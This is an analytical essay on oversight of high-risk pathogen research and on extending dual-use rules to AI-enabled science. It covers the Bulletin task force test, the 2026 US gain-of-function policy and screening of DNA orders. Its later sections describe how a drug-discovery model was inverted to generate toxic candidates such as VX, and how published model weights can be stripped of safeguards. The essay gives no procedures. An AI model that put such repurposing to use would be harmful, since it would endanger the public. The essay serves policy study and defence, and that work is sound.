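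To get some idea of whether governments could enforce their rules, the team ranked the 27 countries by quality of government. Countries in the lower half had 12 of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories but 10 of the 18 that were planned or under construction. This is a reasonable ground for concern about the new laboratories, but it is only indirect evidence about what happens inside a laboratory.

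### A test for research with pandemic risks

In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit organisation, convened an independent task force of 28 experts on high-risk pathogen research. Lentzos and Jesse Bloom directed it, and its chairs were Ravindra Gupta, Shahid Jameel, David Relman and Ameenah Gurib-Fakim, a former president of Mauritius. According to Starkey (2024), the task force presented its report, *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), at UN Headquarters in New York on 28 February 2024. The report is not a UN document.

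The task force proposes that assessment begin with the researchers and their institution, who usually notice a danger first and know the alternatives best. They should ask the WHO framework's questions about proportionate risk and safer alternatives, but they should not be the only assessors, because the people who would suffer in a pandemic are mostly not the ones who gain from the research. The task force wants assessors to consult more widely, and notes that they seldom ask the doctors and public health officials who would have to deal with an outbreak.

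In her slides, Lentzos lists three conditions that the research community and oversight bodies must meet before a project begins. They must show that scientists would do the work safely, securely and responsibly, and that no safer research could achieve the same public health goal. They must also give adequate assurance of substantial near-term benefits, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly worldwide. Once a project is under way, the task force wants local, national and international monitoring.

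Safer research often involves using a stand-in for a dangerous virus. One example is a "pseudotype", a virus particle that carries the dangerous virus's surface protein but lacks the genes it needs to keep multiplying. Scientists can use it to study how the virus enters cells and which antibodies block it, without a maximum-containment laboratory. The task force acknowledges that scientists sometimes have to confirm the results with the real virus, and that some questions can't be studied with a safe substitute. But it reports that journal editors and reviewers almost always ask for experiments with live virus, even when these add nothing useful, and so push scientists towards riskier work.

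The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists report applies this reasoning to experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. Supporters said the results would help with surveillance and vaccine design, but other scientists had already identified many of the important mutations by safer methods. Defenders of such experiments often argue that basic research may bring unforeseeable benefits. The task force replies that the same is true of the safer study the money could have paid for, which is a good answer wherever a safer study exists.

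The condition on benefits is harder to defend. The task force itself says that the benefits of pathogen research usually take a long time to appear and are very uncertain, so few basic scientists could honestly promise substantial benefits soon, let alone a plan for distributing them. The condition would stop very little research if reviewers applied it loosely, but if they applied it strictly, it would stop most basic research within the task force's scope, including some that the task force seems to value.

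Nobody knows how likely a catastrophic accident is. A serious escape is possible, since the last known smallpox outbreak, in Birmingham in 1978, began with an accidental infection from a laboratory. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist on the task force, told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that he didn't know how large the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory leak was. Evidence on which precautions work is also limited, so the task force wants governments to pay for biosafety research. It still calls for specific laws without delay. Even a small probability of a pandemic could justify acting now, given how much harm one does.

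### Plan B

A country's own laws can't protect it from a laboratory accident in another country. To address this, Koblentz and Lentzos proposed in *A Plan B to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a November 2022 article for the website Think Global Health, that a small group of willing states should act first. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they regard the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as broad enough to cover new technologies such as genome editing, but think the mechanisms for keeping it up to date no longer work.

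The 2023 Global BioLabs report describes "minilateralism", which means starting with the smallest number of countries that can have the greatest effect. A small group can agree faster, and no hostile member can block or weaken the agreement. The group can raise its standards and admit new members later.

Several suitable groups already exist. One is the International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, which brings together regulators from 11 countries. Lentzos and her colleagues suggest that this group could check laboratories against ISO 35001, a 2019 international standard for biorisk management. The standard requires managers to assess risks, provide enough resources, train staff, learn from incidents and keep records that an outsider can audit, but it doesn't prescribe equipment. Experts from one country would review laboratories in another, as already happens in nuclear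 safety, and richer countries would help laboratories in poorer ones adopt the standard.

She sees this as an addition to WHO's work. The groups that care most about biorisk management have few members or little power. WHO includes nearly every country, but it has many other priorities and needs broad agreement for any major change. In the longer term, she and her colleagues would like an international system to register and oversee high-risk laboratories. WHO could run it, since it already inspects the two laboratories that keep smallpox virus.

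Plan B's obvious weakness is that the states willing to join probably have good rules already, while many of the new laboratories will be elsewhere. Financial help may persuade a poor country to join, but probably not a government that doesn't want foreigners in its laboratories. Uptake of the ISO standard has also been poor. The 2023 report called it "low-hanging fruit", but RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) found that none of the dozens of laboratories in the Global BioLabs data had signed up to it. EBSA's *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026) reports that twenty scientists and biosafety specialists, writing in the journal PLOS Biology in March 2026, were still calling for stronger international practice.

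### The British model

Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, defends research on dangerous viruses as a necessary part of preparing for pandemics. In the 2026 essay *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, she argues that more animal viruses are jumping to people as the climate changes and farming intensifies. If scientists can work out how a virus would adapt to humans, health authorities can watch for those changes.

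Her example is the H5N1 virus that appeared in American dairy cows in 2024. Researchers at Imperial showed how it had evolved to multiply in the cells of mammals, which brought it closer to infecting people easily. They also found that its adaptation to the udder made it less likely to spread through the air. Both results came soon enough to help officials judge how worried to be.

Barclay thinks the UK's "cautious yet open approach" could be a blueprint for other countries. Scientists there first make genetic changes in a similar but less dangerous virus to learn more before they handle the deadly one. For every project, researchers must give local and national regulators a risk assessment that states what they will do, what they will not do, and how they will respond if something unexpected happens.

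Barclay and Lentzos agree on much, including the use of safer viruses and the need for international rules. British scientists are not the sole judges of their own work. But Barclay describes a check on risk, while the task force would also require scientists to show that their work will benefit the public. The Global BioLabs scores suggest that the UK is a better model for biosafety and biosecurity than for dual-use oversight, for which it had no national law in 2023. Barclay's proposal fits the UK government's biological security strategy, which includes work to strengthen biosafety and biosecurity practices abroad.

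### American policy in late 2026

The United States has taken a much stricter line on "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded gain-of-function research that might be dangerous. The permanent rules followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 U.S. policy on DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the new policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

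The ban applies to federal funding and covers seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct agent. An experiment falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. A footnote adds that assessors should weigh any contribution to new medicines against the harm. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether an experiment meets these criteria.

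If a project only might have one of these outcomes, a federal agency can still fund it after a review. The scientist and a committee at the institution write an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. A single national review body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the agency should fund the project. If dangerous results appear unexpectedly, the scientist must stop work at once and report them within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

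The review body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. This meets one of the task force's demands, since Lipsitch complained in 2024 that the members and deliberations of the existing American panel were secret.

The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

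Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but he said in the same feature that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the banned categories are so broad they will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The tuberculosis cases suggest that the fear of overreach is justified, at least for the suspension.

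Ordinary laboratory safety rules are also changing. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards, strengthens the role of biosafety committees and cuts paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period ended on 19 October.

The American policy is stricter than the test that Lentzos's task force proposed, under which a dangerous experiment could go ahead if it met all three conditions. It is weaker in another respect, because she and Koblentz recommend a national authority with power over both public and private laboratories. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require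 a new law.

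## Extending dual-use rules to AI-enabled science

Rules for pathogen research are based on the assumption that the risky step happens in a laboratory. In March 2022, Lentzos and three co-authors published a short paper in Nature Machine Intelligence about a case where the risky step happened on a company's computer.

### The drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, uses AI to search for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked the firm to explain at a conference how someone might misuse such software. The company had never considered this before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

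The firm's model generates molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, changed it to favour toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

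All of these were computer predictions, and the company did not make or test any of the molecules. Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, calls the work "incredibly preliminary" because nobody checked whether a chemist could produce the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly says that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic.

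Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory joined the paper as experts on dual use. Its proposals were mostly voluntary. It called for scientific conferences to discuss misuse, and for funding applicants to describe the wider effects of their work. It also called for universities to teach ethics to computing students as well as scientists, and for companies to agree on a code of conduct modelled on The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. It suggested a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities. It also suggested that developers keep their models on their own machines and let outsiders send in requests through a controlled interface.

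Two follow-ups appeared in early 2023. In *AI in drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) compared their experience with that of other scientists who had developed powerful technologies without understanding how others could misuse them. The second article, in the Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling, made ten recommendations, which Ekins lists in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They add a waiting list for access, a person who stays in control of the software, and a statement of dual-use potential in publications. The last recommendation is to regulate software and its applications in industry and academia.

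That last item matters because Lentzos had concluded in 2006 that voluntary self-governance has limits. Her position on AI seems consistent with this. In August 2022 she and Ekins discussed why governments need to be more proactive in regulating machine-learning software (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*).

### Was design ever the obstacle?

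Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that people could misuse drug-discovery software but thought the danger almost entirely theoretical. In his view, anyone in the field already knew that a model built to avoid toxicity could be used to seek it instead. Predicting toxicity also leaves out most of what determines whether a chemical would work as a weapon, such as whether anyone can produce it at reasonable cost and whether it stays stable in storage. Existing nerve agents are lethal enough that hardly anyone has a reason to look for new ones. He concluded that regulation would hinder honest researchers without stopping a determined state or a well-funded group.

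Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that those programmes repeatedly showed that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice. She therefore thought regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist then at Johns Hopkins University, replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

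Invernizzi accepted much of the criticism. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), Invernizzi and the other co-authors called the experiment a wake-up call but said it should be seen in context. They argued that older chemical agents would be easier to make than new ones, and that a new one would be just as illegal. They also recalled early fears that 3D printing would let weapon-makers get round export controls, fears that have so far not been borne out.

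The objection is strong against the idea that the 2022 experiment brought anyone much closer to a chemical weapon, but weaker against the paper's main proposals. Training and disclosure require few resources, and it is hard to argue that specialists knew about the problem all along when a firm of specialists had never thought about it.

If making a weapon is harder than designing one, then services that do laboratory work for other people deserve at least as much attention. Lentzos and Invernizzi examined these services in *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Customers of a cloud laboratory write an experiment as computer code and submit it over the internet, robots carry it out, and the results arrive online. At one American company, the average experiment cost $25.

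Lentzos and Invernizzi worried that cloud laboratories would open experiments to more people, reduce the manual skill required and allow work on a larger scale. They were also concerned about privacy, because the people running a cloud laboratory may not know what its robots are doing, whereas a scientist who hires an ordinary contract laboratory has to explain what experiments to do. They advised some scepticism because many of the grand claims came from start-ups and their investors, and because a customer still has to understand the biology when an experiment fails.

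Lentzos and Invernizzi set out several policies that governments were considering. Cloud laboratory companies could regulate themselves, as the DNA synthesis industry had, by checking customers and experiments and securing their networks. Governments could extend export controls, but this would be difficult because cloud laboratories mostly send data across borders, not goods. Or governments could require safety and security measures throughout research, which would mean that companies had to know what they were running. Lentzos and Invernizzi expected companies to dislike the cost of this. Self-regulation would require much the same change, though, because companies would need to know what the experiments were to check them.

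### How much AI helps now

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that chatbots could make existing knowledge available to more people, while design tools trained on biological data could extend what experts can do. He described many of these risks as speculative.

A year later, the critique *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the research on both was young, often speculative and sometimes weak in its methods. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. It recommended studying more precisely how a model would add to the risk of physical harm, running properly controlled experiments, and concentrating on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose ones.

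The best experiment since then, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), partly meets that demand. It was a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that instructions from a chatbot did not replace practical skill in 2025. But the models are now more than a year old, and the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or design tools.

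Developers have become more cautious about their newer models. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It treated its Claude Opus 5.5 model as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Because Anthropic was assessing its own products, its findings carry less weight than a trial, but they cover models that were too new for any published trial of novices from mid-2025 to include.

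Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge summarises a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that AI design tools could already help to design toxins and other simple biological molecules but could not modify or create a dangerous virus. The Academies also found that such tools don't necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. Part of this is already out of date, because scientists have since used AI to generate new genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* records concern that similar methods might work for small viruses with pandemic potential.

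The evidence as a whole justifies precautions that take little effort or are useful anyway, and closer scrutiny of the most capable biological models, but not yet treating every AI tool in biology as dangerous.

### The WHO tools applied to AI models

The biological and chemical weapons conventions already cover AI-designed weapons. Sundaram points out that they ban weapons by their purpose, whatever technology someone used to develop them. The gap is in the oversight of well-meant research. *Virologist Opinions* explains that existing American rules on dual-use research govern how scientists apply a technology but don't limit its development or distribution. Biden administration officials had noticed this gap and set a deadline of April 2026 for guidance on biological research done entirely by computer.

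Fixed lists are another problem. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* criticises the earlier US policy on DURC for relying on lists of agents and experiments, which a versatile model can easily fall outside. The WHO framework deliberately avoided such lists, so it is better placed to cover these models. WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* also counts information technology among the fields whose misuse could threaten public health. But WHO's guidance is general. *From prompts to genomes*, a 2026 paper on AI-designed genomes, draws broad principles from WHO and takes its working controls, such as tests of what a model can do, from elsewhere.

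Lentzos and her co-authors have proposed AI versions of several WHO tools, namely training, controlled access, impact statements for funders and disclosure in publications. Other researchers have argued for reviewing projects and screening DNA orders. Judgments about how well each tool would work on an AI model often rest on analogy with the laboratory.

Project review carries over fairly well to biological models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for weighing their risks and benefits early. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends testing them before release, with priority for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Ekins now thinks researchers should ask before they start whether the work should be done at all, and he applies that question to his own experiment. WHO's question about safer alternatives also applies, because a model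 might lose little of its medical value if its developer left the most sensitive data out of training.

But a model is harder to review than an experiment. An experiment has a plan and an end, while other people can adapt a model for purposes its developer never considered. A committee would have to review the model again after each major change. Most biosafety committees would also need new members, since experts in containment may not know how to test software.

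Conditions on funding would affect university groups, which build many of the biological tools and depend on grants, but would have little effect on a company funded by investment and sales. American policy on pathogen research has the same gap, but it is probably wider for AI because the most capable general models come from private companies.

The 2022 paper is a useful test of publication review. Spiez Laboratory approved the text before the authors submitted it. The authors had left out sensitive details, and the editor and reviewers removed more. Publication took five months. The journal then mistakenly released the paper before telling the authors, who learned of its release from blogs. When people wrote to ask for the molecules, Ekins refused.

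So careful review is possible, even if the last step went wrong. It is less clear how much the review protected, because the company had used software and data that anyone could obtain, and by von Csefalvay's account any specialist could have repeated the work without the missing details. Review before publication is more useful when the paper comes with a new model. But a developer can put a model online without writing a paper, and then no editor sees it. Editors who do see a model may not be able to judge it. Publishers at WHO's 2025 meeting acknowledged this when they asked for more expertise in AI.

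Training probably carries over best to AI-enabled science, and Lentzos and her co-authors put much of their effort into it. Brackmann and colleagues observe that researchers' intentions are often less of a problem than their failure to notice the dual-use potential of their work. The organizers of the Spiez conferences ask speakers what harm their research could do, and report that this has made many participants think again. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, for example, decided to restrict access to its future models after a single invitation to think about misuse. One firm's experience proves little about training in general, but it fits the Swiss finding that discussion helps scientists more than the text of a code of conduct. Training now also needs to reach programmers who have never taken a biology course and have no biosafety officer to ask.

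Controlling access to AI models has precedents in laboratory locks and registers, and in WHO's advice that companies verify their customers. Ekins told Scientific American that an interface could limit who uses a model, how many molecules they request and whether it produces toxic ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports wide use of access controls for both language models and biological tools.

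These controls work only while the developer keeps control of the model. Sandbrink warned that once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas laboratories can track physical samples and inspectors can have them removed. Review therefore matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights. The WHO framework's final step, in which users review the results and adapt, comes too late for that decision.

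Holding models back has drawbacks. Sandbrink noted that open release helps research and can help outsiders find risks, while exclusive access could deepen inequality. WHO's values of openness and fairness also favor wider access. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict the few models with abilities relevant to pandemics and leave the rest open. The proposals for testing before release would allow roughly this.

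Screening DNA orders avoids the problem of copied models because it applies when a design is turned into a physical thing. It works the same way whether the design came from a person, a public model or a stolen one. Sandbrink considered screening especially effective and wanted governments to make it compulsory. Screening methods will have to improve, since AI may produce harmful designs that don't resemble anything already known. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that American screening rules still don't bind all private suppliers, the weakness that WHO illustrated with its imaginary student.

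Screening DNA would not have stopped anyone from making the molecules in the 2022 experiment, however, because chemists make such compounds without ordering DNA. According to the paper, chemical synthesis companies face few if any checks on new toxic substances. A safeguard at the physical stage therefore has to cover those companies, and cloud laboratories as well.

Most of WHO's tools depend on someone with authority over the scientist, such as a university, a funder or an editor, so they are hard to apply to developers who work outside research institutions. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals needed nobody's permission to run its software overnight, and neither would a person working alone with a downloaded model. The Belfer Center finds that safeguards on the most advanced models are mostly voluntary and vary from company to company, and it recommends that licensed private auditors enforce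 standards set by government. Canada's pathogen law is a simpler precedent. A similar law for high-risk biological models would apply to companies and universities alike, but it would have to define those models clearly enough for a small firm to know whether it has built one.
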